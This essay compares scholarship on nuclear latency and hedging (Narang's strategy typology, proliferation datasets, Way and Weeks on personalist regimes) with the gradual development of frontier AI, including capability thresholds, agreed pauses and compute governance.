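# Nuclear latency and hedging as a model for gradual AI development

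## Nuclear latency, hedging and frontier AI: the background

Nuclear latency is the condition of a country that has much or all of what it needs to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. Nuclear hedging is the strategy of deliberately keeping open the option to get a nuclear weapon fairly quickly, without deciding to get one. Both ideas bear on the old puzzle of why far more states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons than have built them. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, count some thirty states that explored acquiring them between the 1950s and the 1980s. Nine states have them today, and South Africa built six but later dismantled them.

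People who compare artificial intelligence with nuclear weapons mostly study the history of the states that built them, including the Manhattan Project, the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the treaties that followed. But AI developers add capability gradually, with technology that largely serves civilian ends. On its face, their position is more like that of the countries that could have built a bomb but didn't.

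Scholars disagree about how many such countries there have been. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, reviews two well-known counts. Stephen Meyer found 34 states able to build a bomb in 1982, and Richard Stoll, updating Meyer's data, found 48 in 1992. Sagan thinks both numbers are too high because neither Meyer nor Stoll checked whether a state could make the material a bomb needs. Meyer treated a car industry, or car assembly plus radio and television manufacture, as evidence of expertise in explosives and electronics. Stoll assumed that any state could buy uranium. Yet his 1992 list left out North Korea, which had by then removed fuel rods containing plutonium from its reactor and would test a weapon in 2006.

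A stricter count in 1977 by Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues named nine states with full access to the necessary material and estimated that each was within a year of a bomb: Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. Sagan faults this estimate too, because it assumed every government had American competence and Cold War urgency. Still, only South Africa of the nine went on to build a weapon, so the puzzle remains even with the smaller number.

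Part of the gap may exist because analysts misread governments' intentions. In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, Levite (2019), a former senior official of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, argues that intelligence analysts and later researchers saw an intention to build the bomb where governments had little or none, because they did not seriously consider other reasons for nuclear activity. In the earlier *Never Say Never Again*, Levite had given most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged would-be nuclear states to hold back. The two explanations conflict slightly, because the more governments there were that never wanted the bomb, the fewer Washington had to dissuade.

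### What a bomb requires and what the treaty permits

A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a state has to produce in specialised plants. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Sagan points out that no state could build its own weapon without one of these two capabilities. The state must then turn the material into a working device, a step called weaponization, and acquire a means of delivery, such as a missile or an aircraft. Levite and Dalton add two requirements beyond hardware: armed forces able to guard, maintain and command the weapons, and a political strategy for the whole undertaking.

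Some of these steps also serve a civilian nuclear programme. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, so a country may build an enrichment plant to make its own fuel, and the same technology can enrich uranium to weapons grade. Some countries reprocess used fuel to recover plutonium for their reactors. A civilian programme also trains the engineers, chemists and physicists whom a weapons programme would want. Weaponization is much harder to justify as civilian work, but some work on delivery can be justified that way because space rockets share technology with long-range missiles.

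The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty does not define "manufacture", and it does not limit enrichment or the amount of weapons-usable material a member may hold under safeguards. A member may withdraw on security grounds with ninety days' notice.

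Levite and Dalton see this looseness as a concession made to secure the treaty. Governments that might have wanted the bomb would renounce it only if they kept some way of getting it in an extreme emergency, and the negotiators understood this. A participant at a 2014 workshop, which Pilat summarises in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, went further, saying that permitting latency and hedging was essential to the treaty's entry into force.

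Under IAEA safeguards, inspectors check whether a state's declarations of nuclear material and activities are correct and complete, but no international body has a mandate to check weaponization or delivery systems. Iran tested the limits of this system by enriching uranium to 60 percent, although few peaceful uses require more than 20 percent. It was the only state without nuclear weapons enriching to that level until its enrichment plants were bombed in 2025, and its officials maintained throughout that international law allowed the programme.

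### Capability without intention, and the reverse

The broad definition of latency comes from the 2014 workshop that Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Wilson Center held in Washington. Under this definition, a latent state has many or all of the technologies, facilities, materials, expertise and other resources necessary for nuclear weapons, "without full operational weaponization". The participants recognised that latency in this sense is not evidence of intent. Some wanted a more precise definition, while others preferred to keep it inclusive.

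Hedging is about intent. Levite's 2002 article defined it as "a national strategy lying between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback", where rollback means abandoning a weapons effort. His later essay with Dalton describes a hedging state as one that develops the capabilities it would need for a weapon but chooses, for the time being, to go no further. In *Seeking the Bomb*, the political scientist Vipin Narang counts Japan and Sweden as hedgers.

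Canada had latency without hedging. Wohlstetter's team listed it in 1977 as a year from a bomb, but its government had no known plan to keep a weapons option. Taiwan came close to hedging without latency. According to Levite and Dalton, Taiwanese officials said early in their programme's development, while they were still building the capability, that they wanted to reach the verge of a weapon. Taiwan is a less clear example than Canada, though, because Wohlstetter's team already credited it with access to fissile material in 1977, and because a government that hedges for years without acquiring any capability has no option to keep open.

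Levite and Dalton use "latency" more narrowly than the workshop did, for capabilities that a state accumulates without intending a weapons option. By their definition, a state that hedges is no longer latent. The workshop's broader sense is more useful for a comparison with AI, because an observer can establish what a state or a company could do before asking the harder question of what it wants.

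### Building a frontier AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A developer first needs compute, which means many thousands of specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on export controls and cyber security, notes that a small number of firms in two states produce the most capable models. It lists the cost of training and the concentration of computing power among the obstacles for everyone else.

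The first and largest computation is usually pretraining. The model is a network with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. The developer feeds it text, the model predicts each next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After weeks or months of this, the network has learned a great deal about language, facts and code, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. The developer then trains it further by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding responses that people or other models rate highly, and setting it problems in mathematics or programming whose solutions a computer can check.

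Developers test models throughout this process and after it. They measure ordinary performance and look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Several have defined capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Companies often use a finished model internally before any outsider sees it, and they may use it to help write the code for its successor. To release the model, the developer may keep the weights and sell access over the internet, which it can later withdraw. If it instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot get them back.

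AI development differs from the nuclear route in two ways. First, training a model is expensive but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, whereas a state that wants a second bomb has to produce more fissile material. Second, no stage of AI development corresponds neatly to weaponization. A country can run nuclear power stations without doing any weapons work, but the training that makes a model good at finding software flaws for its owner also makes it good at finding them for an intruder.

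### What scholars have drawn from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveys 43 English-language articles, preprints and reports that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. It excludes works that barely engage with a nuclear case or make no recommendation for AI.

Hatz sorts the 43 works by the problem they address. One group studies the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Toby Ord, for example, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that no AI developer should count on secrecy to gain time for safety research. Another group deals with strategy between rival powers. Stafford and colleagues find in a formal model that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it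 encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Many more of the works discuss international institutions. The IAEA is their favourite template, but it is often criticised as a model for AI because software is harder to monitor than uranium. The newest group draws lessons from the regulation of nuclear power stations for domestic rules on AI safety, inspection and liability.

Critics of the analogy object that AI, unlike the bomb, is a general-purpose technology, that private firms lead its development, that outsiders have trouble detecting it, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its danger. Hatz grants these differences but argues that the analogy is still useful. It provides a vocabulary for strategic problems and warnings about policies that failed, or that would fail if applied to AI. The boldness of early plans for international nuclear control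 also makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss.

This standard is easy to meet, because an analogy can be instructive whether it fits or fails. Hatz's finding therefore leaves open whether any particular account of nuclear behaviour describes AI correctly.

Hatz's survey does not discuss latency or hedging. Neither term appears in its text or in the titles of the works it cites, though some of those works may still take up the idea. A few come close to it. Hickey, for instance, asks how inspectors could tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones, and a civilian enrichment plant poses the same problem. The omission matters because the objection about general-purpose technology applies less strongly to research on latency than to research on arsenals, since latency research begins with technology that has ordinary civilian uses. But the objection about private firms is just as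 strong for latency. Participants in the 2014 workshop discussed whether corporations could have latent capability and reached no consensus.

### Stopping short of what?

A hedging state stops short of building a bomb. In AI, at least three different things can correspond to the bomb, and each has to be considered separately.

The first is a follower that stops short of the frontier. Most countries have no company able to build a leading model and depend on foreign suppliers. *Sovereign by necessity* treats access to such models as part of national cyber defence, warns that a supplier country can revoke it, and judges a home-grown substitute only partly feasible for all but a few states. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, want Europe to acquire "AI latency" instead, the capacity to build a good enough system quickly in a crisis. Like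 a nuclear hedger, a follower forgoes something that others have already built and shown to work, but the AI frontier moves every few months.

A company or government at the frontier of AI that could train a more capable model may also hold off because the result might be unsafe. Governments that hedged in the 1960s knew what a bomb was and what it did, but nobody has built the dangerous AI system that a developer would be trying to avoid. The developer has to guess at what level of capability the danger begins, and its capability thresholds are a record of those guesses.

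The remaining case is an agreed pause, in which two or more states undertake not to train models beyond a certain level but keep their chips, engineers and methods. Disarmament is a better nuclear parallel here than Japan or Canada. The 2014 workshop's participants expected latency to persist in a world without nuclear weapons, and one of them argued that disarmament could make hedging the norm. Pilat's report also warns that states could rapidly reverse disarmament and that latency would make crises highly unstable. A pause in AI might be harder to reverse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a technical proposal, describes chips that could require the approval of several states before a large new training run begins. If engineers can make these chips resistant to tampering, they would prevent a state from starting such a run without approval, whereas IAEA safeguards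 can only raise the alarm when a state misuses its nuclear material.

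## Studies of the decision to build a bomb, and what they leave out

Political scientists who use statistics to study the spread of nuclear weapons usually try to explain when a government decides to seek them. They score every country for every year and look for the conditions under which the score changes. This standard approach is a go/no-go model, because it reduces a long and often muddled national history to a decision with a date. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a 2014 special issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, note that most of the contributors use or improve on the same measures of whether a state explores, pursues, acquires or possesses nuclear weapons. A hedging state fits these measures badly, since it may spend decades getting closer to a bomb without deciding to have one.

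### How the scores work

Most of this research relies on two datasets. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divide the route to a bomb into three stages. A state explores when its leaders authorise a look at the weapons option, or when they tie nuclear research to a defence agency that would run a weapons effort. It pursues when it makes an explicit effort to get weapons, and it acquires when it has a weapon. France, for example, explored from 1946 to 1953, pursued from 1954 to 1959 and acquired in 1960. Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use two stages, having a weapons programme and having weapons.

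To estimate the chance that a country moves up a stage, Singh and Way use hazard models, a technique familiar from studies of how long patients survive after treatment. The usual form of the equation is:

h_i(t) = h_0(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_k x_k)

The hazard h_i(t) is roughly the chance that country i starts pursuing weapons in year t, given that it has not started before. The baseline hazard, h_0(t), is that chance for a country whose characteristics are all zero. Each x is a characteristic, such as having a nuclear-armed rival, and each β is the weight the researchers estimate for it from the data. A country leaves the sample once it starts pursuing weapons.

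Because the weights are in an exponent, each characteristic multiplies the risk. A yes-or-no characteristic with a weight of 0.91 multiplies the baseline risk by about 2.5. If the baseline is 2 in 1,000 per year, the risk rises to 5 in 1,000, and the chance of starting a programme within twenty years rises from about 4 percent to nearly 10 percent. Starting a programme is so rare that most countries would not do it even with a large multiplier.

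The predictors that recur in this literature are threats from other states, alliances with great powers, technological resources and regional ambition. Jo and Gartzke's codebook (2006) has a longer list, which includes the conventional strength of other states, a rival's nuclear programme, a nuclear-armed protector, diplomatic isolation, domestic unrest, democracy, membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the share of the world's states that have joined it.

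Jo and Gartzke's list also includes latent capability, which they score from zero to seven. A country gets one point each for having uranium deposits, making steel or aluminium, making nitric or sulphuric acid, making nitrogen fertiliser, producing both vehicles and radios or televisions, having run a reactor for three years, and generating enough electricity. The index closely follows Stephen Meyer's, so Sagan's complaint that a car industry is poor evidence of bomb-making skill applies to it too.

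In the go/no-go model, latency is one possible cause of the decision to build a bomb, whereas in the hedging account it is itself a government's choice and the outcome to be explained. A researcher using the first model can find that capable states are more likely to seek weapons without learning why some governments became capable in the first place.

### Personalist rulers and the bomb

For years these studies suggested that a country's form of government hardly mattered. Singh and Way found no clear effect of democracy, and Jo and Gartzke found a negligible one. In his 2011 review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Sagan treated this as one of the field's few points of agreement.

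In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argue that earlier studies, including Way's own, compared the wrong groups. A junta or a ruling party can restrain a dictator and sometimes remove him, as the Soviet party leadership removed Khrushchev. In a personalist regime, one leader controls policy, appointments and the security forces, and nobody around him can stop him.

Way and Weeks think such a ruler has both a stronger motive to seek nuclear weapons and fewer obstacles. He needs protection from foreign enemies but fears his own generals. Saddam Hussein, for example, restricted communication even between senior officers, which made it nearly impossible for the Iraqi army to plan or train. A nuclear programme could give him military power without that danger, because it would empower scientists, who are unlikely to stage a coup. The ruler can also spend what he likes on it. In the 1990s,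 North Korea paid for its programme while many of its people starved.

The test in the January 2012 draft of the article covers the years 1946 to 2009 and up to 195 countries. To measure personalism up to 1999, Way and Weeks use eight yes-or-no questions from Barbara Geddes's research on dictatorships, such as whether high office depends on the leader's favour and whether he personally controls the security forces. Mao and Stalin count as personalist on this measure, while Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not. For later years, Way and Weeks use an update by Joseph Wright.

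Way and Weeks deliberately use few controls. A personalist ruler may pick more fights with his neighbours, and those fights may push him towards a bomb, so holding conflict constant would remove part of the effect they want to measure. They instead use the number of neighbouring countries as a proxy for danger, since a ruler's style of government is unlikely to change it. They also control for material power and income per head, and in separate checks they add the usual measures of conflict and rivalry.

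Before any controls, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 percent of their years by Singh and Way's dates, against 2.1 percent for all other regimes. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7 percent. With all the controls and without the smallest economies, the odds that a personalist regime was pursuing weapons in a given year were about five times those of other regimes on the first set of dates and six times on the second. Other autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies.

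The estimates for the control variables are less stable. In the simplest model that uses Singh and Way's dates, each additional neighbour nearly triples the odds of pursuit. When Way and Weeks add income per head, the multiplier falls to about 1.2 and is no longer statistically significant, largely because economic data are missing for many countries and years. In the same model, an extra one percent of the world's material capabilities raises the odds by about 70 percent, while income per head makes no clear difference.

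Years spent pursuing a weapon are a poor measure of the decision to build one, though, because incompetent programmes last longer. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that rulers of weakly institutionalised states tend to wreck their weapons projects by meddling in the scientists' work. Libya's programme ran from 1970 to 2003 in Singh and Way's data and produced no weapon. If Hymans is right, personalist regimes could account for more years of pursuit in the data without starting programmes more often than other regimes.

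Way and Weeks answer an earlier version of this objection by setting aside the length of programmes and using the hazard model to estimate only the risk of starting one. In their models, the risk is 2.4 to 3.2 times as high for personalist regimes as for others, depending on the dates and controls. This supports their argument, but the evidence that personalist rulers start programmes more often is weaker than the evidence that they spend more years seeking a bomb. Singh and Way record only 17 starts in the period, and Jo and Gartzke 15. For the estimate of 2.49 in the simplest model, the reported standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 0.9, slightly less risk than other regimes, to about 6.7.

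The two findings are compatible, since personalist rulers may be both more eager to get the bomb and worse at building it, as Way and Weeks expect. This matters for latency because a ruler who badly wants a weapon but manages his laboratories poorly will be slow to build up the capability that a competent hedger has.

### When does a programme start, and when is it finished?

These findings all depend on how nuclear programmes are dated. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) list five serious problems with the quantitative literature, the first being that programmes' start and end dates are ambiguous. They criticise researchers for rarely checking whether their findings hold with different dates.

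Jo and Gartzke's rules show how the ambiguity arises. Jo and Gartzke date a weapons programme from the year in which the country's highest decision-maker authorised it. That works for France, where Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France gave the order in December 1954. For states that never admitted to a programme, such an order is usually impossible to find, so they use the year in which the suspect state visibly increased its nuclear activities, such as building or buying reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants.

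These studies date Iraq's programme from 1973, when Baghdad began negotiating to buy French reactors. They date Iran's from 1974, when the country founded an atomic energy organisation and signed a ten-year fuel contract with the United States, and North Korea's from 1982, when South Korean intelligence first reported construction at Yongbyon.

For a secretive state, accumulating nuclear capability counts as evidence of a decision to build a bomb. This is a serious problem for studying hedging, because a government that expands its nuclear industry to keep its options open gets the same score as one that has resolved to build a bomb, provided that observers already suspect it. Japan later built enrichment and reprocessing plants on a far larger scale than anything Iraq had in 1973, but Jo and Gartzke record no Japanese weapons programme after 1945.

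Even copies of the same coding can differ. Jo and Gartzke's codebook dates Taiwan's programme from 1967 and South Korea's from 1971, but the appendix to Way and Weeks's draft gives Jo and Gartzke's dates as 1976 and 1972. Because the whole sample has so few programme starts, such discrepancies could affect the results.

Way and Weeks give the best reply to Montgomery and Sagan by running every model on both sets of dates. They also remove North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time, and the effect of personalism remains each time, so no single dictator produced the result. These checks do less to address the more basic worry that both datasets depend on programmes having a starting date.

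Montgomery and Sagan also object that researchers neglect prestige and bureaucratic power, and that they use poor proxies for many of the factors they do include. The second criticism applies to Way and Weeks's count of neighbours. Belgium and Israel each have four land neighbours, so by that measure they are in equal danger.

The end of a programme is no easier to date. Jacques Hymans (2010), in a study of when a state counts as nuclear-armed, describes how American intelligence agencies changed their test for North Korea. In the 1980s they wanted to know whether it would "develop and test" a weapon. By the early 1990s they had lost confidence in testing as an indicator. They asserted that North Korea had weapons because it had allegedly accumulated a significant quantity of fissile material (the IAEA's term for roughly the amount one bomb requires) and intended to use it for a bomb. Analysts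 with quite different politics agreed that this supposed arsenal helped explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 but not North Korea.

The datasets also use different criteria for when a country acquired nuclear weapons. Singh and Way's updated dataset puts North Korea's acquisition in 2006, the year of its first test, though the intelligence agencies' later standard would place it in the early 1990s. Jo and Gartzke count India as nuclear-armed from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly, even though it had exploded a device in 1974. They count Pakistan from 1987, when the scientist A. Q. Khan strongly hinted that his country could build a bomb.

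Dating North Korea's bomb earlier would remove about fifteen years of pursuit under a personalist regime from Way and Weeks's data, but their result holds even without North Korea. Hymans's point is a bigger problem for the idea that states become nuclear-armed at a clear moment. If a state is nuclear-armed once it has enough material and the intent to build a bomb, then only intent separates a hedger like Japan from a nuclear power, because Japan has held far more than one bomb's worth of plutonium for decades.

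### Four states scored twice

Comparing Japan, Sweden, Libya and Iraq in 1977 shows how much depends on which outcome a researcher chooses to study. That year is convenient because it is when Albert Wohlstetter's team published its list of nine states with full access to bomb material.

| State | Singh and Way, updated | Jo and Gartzke | Seeking a bomb in 1977? | On Wohlstetter's 1977 list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
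| Japan | No entry | Programme 1943–45 | No | Yes |
| Sweden | Explored 1946–69, never pursued | Programme 1946–69 | No | Yes |
| Libya | Pursued 1970–2003 | No entry | Yes / No | No |
| Iraq | Explored 1976–82, pursued 1982–95 | Programme 1973–2002 | Exploring / Yes | No |

(Where the two datasets disagree about 1977, Singh and Way's answer comes first.)

In 1977, Sweden and Japan had access to the material for a bomb but were not seeking one. Libya and Iraq lacked that access, but at least one dataset records them as seeking one. Sweden and Japan were parliamentary democracies, while Colonel Gaddafi ruled Libya and Saddam Hussein was about to take the presidency of Iraq. A researcher who knew only these four states would conclude from the pursuit scores that personalist rule makes a country more dangerous, and from the latency scores that it makes a country less capable.

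The pursuit scores are unreliable. Singh and Way count 34 years of pursuit for Libya and none for Sweden, which they judged to have only explored building a bomb. Jo and Gartzke count 24 years of a weapons programme for Sweden and leave Libya out of their data.

Four chosen cases can show only that a reversal is possible, so the full lists for 1977 are better evidence. All of Wohlstetter's nine states except South Africa and Taiwan were parliamentary democracies. Singh and Way's updated dates show six states pursuing weapons that year: India, Pakistan, Libya, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan. India was the only full democracy among them, and it had just emerged from two years of emergency rule. South Africa and Taiwan are also the only states on both lists.

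The most likely reason for the difference is wealth. Rich countries, most of them democracies, built nuclear power stations in the 1960s and 1970s, and some also built fuel plants. A government can acquire latency this way without considering weapons or overruling its finance minister. Personalist rule may free a leader to defy opposition, but that freedom matters less for a civilian fuel programme, which meets much less resistance. Mismanagement also adds to the difference, because a regime that runs complex projects badly will have fewer working plants to count.

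Differences in latency between regimes would also appear even if all governments were equally rich and competent, because a state leaves the latent group when it builds a weapon. If personalist rulers build a bomb sooner once they can, fewer of them will be latent in any given year, and researchers will find latency concentrated among regimes that were content to stop short of a weapon.

One result in Way and Weeks bears on this indirectly. When they count exploration as well as pursuit, which adds milder cases like Switzerland and Sweden, the estimated odds for personalist regimes fall from about five times those of other regimes to about 3.4 times, with the full set of controls. The effect is still significant, and the two estimates are too imprecise for the difference between them to prove much. Exploration is also a measure of interest in weapons, not of capability.

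A direct test would estimate the effect of regime type on latency, holding wealth constant. No established estimate of this kind seems to exist to compare with Way and Weeks's. Matthew Fuhrmann's 2024 book *Influence without Arms* and the articles of Rachel Whitlark and Rupal Mehta deal mainly with what latency does for the states that have it. There is evidence that latent states with personalist rulers start more international conflicts than other latent states, but this doesn't show which rulers acquire latency in the first place. The effect of regime type on latency is therefore unknown, and the 1977 lists are only a reason to doubt that it matches the effect on pursuit.

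### Which governments would push AI furthest

Way and Weeks's finding, which points to personalist dictatorships, would be a poor guide to frontier AI. The leading firms are in the United States and China, which stand out for their money, chips, engineers and large technology companies. These resemble the conditions behind latency more than the conditions behind a secret weapons programme. Two countries, one a democracy and the other a one-party state, also give little basis for estimating the effect of regime type.

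Regime type could matter more where there is a real decision to make and somebody is in a position to object. Examples are a government that wants its developers to train a system their own safety staff consider too dangerous, and a government deciding whether to break an agreed pause. In both cases, the number of people who can say no to the leader is likely to matter, as Way and Weeks argue it does for the bomb. Their argument about coups may also apply to AI, since a ruler who distrusts his generals has an obvious use for surveillance and weapons that need fewer loyal officers.

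Hymans's finding applies less well to AI. A personalist ruler who would ruin a domestic AI laboratory can still download a model with published weights or pay a foreign company for access, and neither was possible with a bomb. He would not reach the frontier, but he could use what others had built a few months earlier.

The nuclear studies also have no equivalent of the private AI firm. Geddes's questions are about politburos, officer corps and secret police. Similar questions for AI would have to cover whether a company's board can overrule its chief executive, and whether the state can overrule the company. Until someone collects such data, chips and capital are the better predictors of who reaches the frontier. Constraints on leaders could plausibly predict who would cross a line once there, but this has not been tested.

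## How hedging works, and the kinds of state that do it

A government can hedge for decades without making any decision that a researcher could date. It usually starts with a nuclear programme that civilian purposes alone would justify, such as electricity, a secure fuel supply or research. The programme also shortens the route to a weapon. Fissile material has traditionally been the hardest part of a bomb to produce, so a country with its own enrichment or reprocessing plant has done much of the work before anyone proposes building a weapon.

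The government can then put off the decision to build a bomb with little added risk. Suppose it sees a 2 percent chance each year of a crisis in which it would need one. Without a nuclear industry, it might take ten years to build a bomb, so each year of waiting carries an expected 0.2 years without protection. If fuel plants cut the delay to one year, the figure falls to 0.02. Building the bomb immediately would remove only that 0.02, and it could bring sanctions, angry allies and alarmed neighbours. This estimate leaves out the chance that a crisis develops too fast for even a one-year delay, or that an enemy bombs the plants first. But it shows why a government might stop once it can build a bomb quickly.

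After some years, postponing the decision on whether to build weapons becomes the policy, because each new government inherits plants that are already paid for and has no pressing reason to close them or use them for weapons. Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, a monograph from the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, finds that some hedgers want only to explore their options, some want to extract concessions, and others use hedging as cover for slow progress towards a bomb. Because the same plants can serve all of these aims, a government can switch from one to another without building anything new.

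### Narang's decision tree

Levite proposed hedging in 2002 to explain the behaviour of many states, and he treated it as a single strategy. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided it into three kinds and distinguished these from three ways of actively seeking a bomb. A sprinter builds openly and as fast as it can, a state in sheltered pursuit builds while a major power tolerates and protects its programme, and a hider builds in secret. Hedgers prepare the means to build a bomb later. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), which develops the theory, Narang argues that hedgers "do not fail to develop nuclear weapons", because they have chosen not to try yet.

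Narang predicts a state's strategy by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, which Shaw (2022) sets out in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of Narang's book. The first is whether the state faces an acute security threat. If it doesn't, Narang expects technical hedging, in which the government develops the relevant technology and its position on weapons is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". Brazil is an example.

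In Narang's account, a state that faces an acute threat but has a great power's formal promise of protection becomes an insurance hedger. It shortens the time it would need to build a bomb in case the promise fails, and its position is "explicitly not now, but explicitly in the future if X happens". West Germany, which had American protection against the Soviet Union, built up a strong civilian nuclear industry, partly in case the Americans abandoned it. It also persuaded the United States to station nuclear weapons on its territory for German forces to use in a war.

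A threatened state without a protector becomes a hard hedger if its political leaders don't agree on getting the bomb. Its position is "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". Switzerland stood outside NATO and considered nuclear weapons until the late 1960s. Switzer (2024), in a review also titled *Seeking The Bomb*, attributes its restraint to doubt at home about whether a bomb would deter an attack or make the country less safe. Neither technical difficulty nor foreign interference stopped it.

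A state stops hedging once its leaders agree to build the bomb. In Narang's account, its strategy then depends on whether other countries could stop the programme by force or economic pressure. The Soviet Union was too powerful to be stopped, so it sprinted. A more vulnerable state needs a major power that will tolerate the programme because the state is useful to it in some other way. Pakistan had one after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, when the United States cared more about fighting the Soviets than about Pakistan's nuclear programme. A vulnerable state without such a patron has to hide its programme, as South Africa did.

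The order of the questions matters because Narang considers domestic agreement only for states that are threatened and unprotected. He suggests that a lack of domestic consensus may also restrain Japan, which he classes as an insurance hedger, though Shaw notes that nobody has demonstrated this. If Narang is right, an observer who sees a protected state holding back cannot tell whether its protector or a lack of domestic consensus is restraining it.

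### How often each strategy produced a bomb

Narang's 2017 article identifies 47 strategies among 29 states, so many governments changed course at least once. Narang says his theory correctly explains more than 85 percent of the strategies, which is high for research on proliferation. Thompson's 2021 master's thesis at Leiden University, *An Analysis of Nuclear Acquisition Theory Hedging Strategies*, cites a study by Mark Bell that examined more than thirty proposed causes of proliferation and found that most explained past cases poorly and predicted new ones even worse. But Narang's figure measures how well his theory fits known history, and he says a full test was beyond the scope of the article.

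In the book, success rates differ sharply by strategy. All five sprinters (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) got the bomb, as did the three sheltered pursuers (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea). Of the ten states that tried to build one in secret, only South Africa succeeded. Hedging can also end in a weapon, as it did in India, the remaining nuclear power, which Narang treats as a hard hedger for part of its history.

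One success in ten doesn't prove that secrecy is a bad strategy, because states hide when they are vulnerable and have no patron, and the same states might have failed by any other route. The perfect record of sheltered pursuit is also limited evidence, since it rests on only three cases and not everyone accepts all of them. In a review of *Seeking the Bomb* for an Islamabad institute, Abdul Moiz Khan objects to counting Pakistan as sheltered, because Washington cut off aid in 1979 and pressed France to withhold a reprocessing plant. The timing mostly favours Narang, because the United States eased its pressure after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and imposed sanctions again in 1990, the year after Soviet troops left. Khan's better point is that American officials doubted Pakistan could finish a bomb on its own. If he is right, some of what Narang calls shelter happened because those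 officials underestimated Pakistan.

Outcomes are harder to judge for hedgers, because a hedge has no set end date. Of the roughly thirty countries Eisenstadt credits with some latency, ten acquired nuclear weapons and nearly all the others hedged in some form. By this rough count, hedging usually ends without a bomb. However, Eisenstadt's hedgers include Iraq, Libya, Syria and Taiwan, which Narang counts as hiders. Some of this disagreement may come from classifying the same country at different dates. Iraq, for instance, began with a visible reactor programme in the 1970s and continued in secret after Israel bombed its main facility in 1981.

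### Three ways out of a hedge

Eisenstadt distinguishes three ways a hedging state that decides it wants a weapon can get from its civilian plants to a bomb. In an overt breakout, the state uses its declared plants to make weapons-grade material and builds a weapon from it, either while still in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after withdrawing. Other states can see this happening, so the state must expect them to react before it has a weapon. North Korea is the only member of the treaty to have taken this route.

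In a sneak-out, the state produces the material at a secret plant that inspectors don't visit. This avoids an early reaction as long as nobody finds the plant. Eisenstadt lists five states that tried it: Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran. All were caught before they succeeded. His list overlaps with Narang's hiders and supports the same conclusion.

In a creep-out, the state increases its production of fissile material step by step at declared plants, under inspection. Eisenstadt calls this a breakout in slow motion. To get a weapon, the state must still divert the material to a secret site or break out openly. Until then, a creep-out looks almost identical to continued hedging. Inspectors can report that the stockpile has grown, but the growth doesn't show whether the government only wants a larger option to build weapons or has already decided to build one.

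Eisenstadt uses a broader definition of breakout than most specialists do. He would count moving highly enriched uranium to an uninspected site as breakout, even if nobody has started making a weapon, because waiting for evidence of bomb-making may leave too little time to respond. His definition raises the risk of false alarms, since it treats some ambiguous acts as proof of intent.

### Is latency too vague to explain anything?

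Christopher Ford, who worked on nonproliferation in the first Trump administration, thinks that latency is real and can deter an adversary to some extent. But in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024), he also calls it "somewhat slippery". How close a country is to a bomb is a matter of degree, and in theory almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build one if it wanted to. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report already recognised in 1946 that any country hosting a nuclear power plant might seize it for weapons, and that only the fear of others doing the same would reliably prevent this.

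If every advanced industrial country is latent, latency cannot explain why some behave differently from others. Researchers can narrow the category by requiring proof that a government meant to keep a weapons option, but few cases then qualify, because governments seldom record a decision to leave open whether they will build weapons.

Eisenstadt defines hedging as latency plus intent, but he accepts research or infrastructure "indicative of possible intent" as a sign of it. Capability then counts as evidence of intent, which helps explain why nearly every latent state without a bomb is on his list of hedgers. He also includes states that only appear to maintain an option, so a government that was bluffing could count as a hedger without any latency.

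Levite answers part of the objection in his 2019 chapter. To guard against misreadings by analysts, he lists other reasons a state might appear to want nuclear weapons and asks researchers to consider them. Nuclear programmes take many years to mature, and their motives can change along the way. Analysts therefore have time to investigate a state's intent, rather than infer it from one building, and perhaps to influence it.

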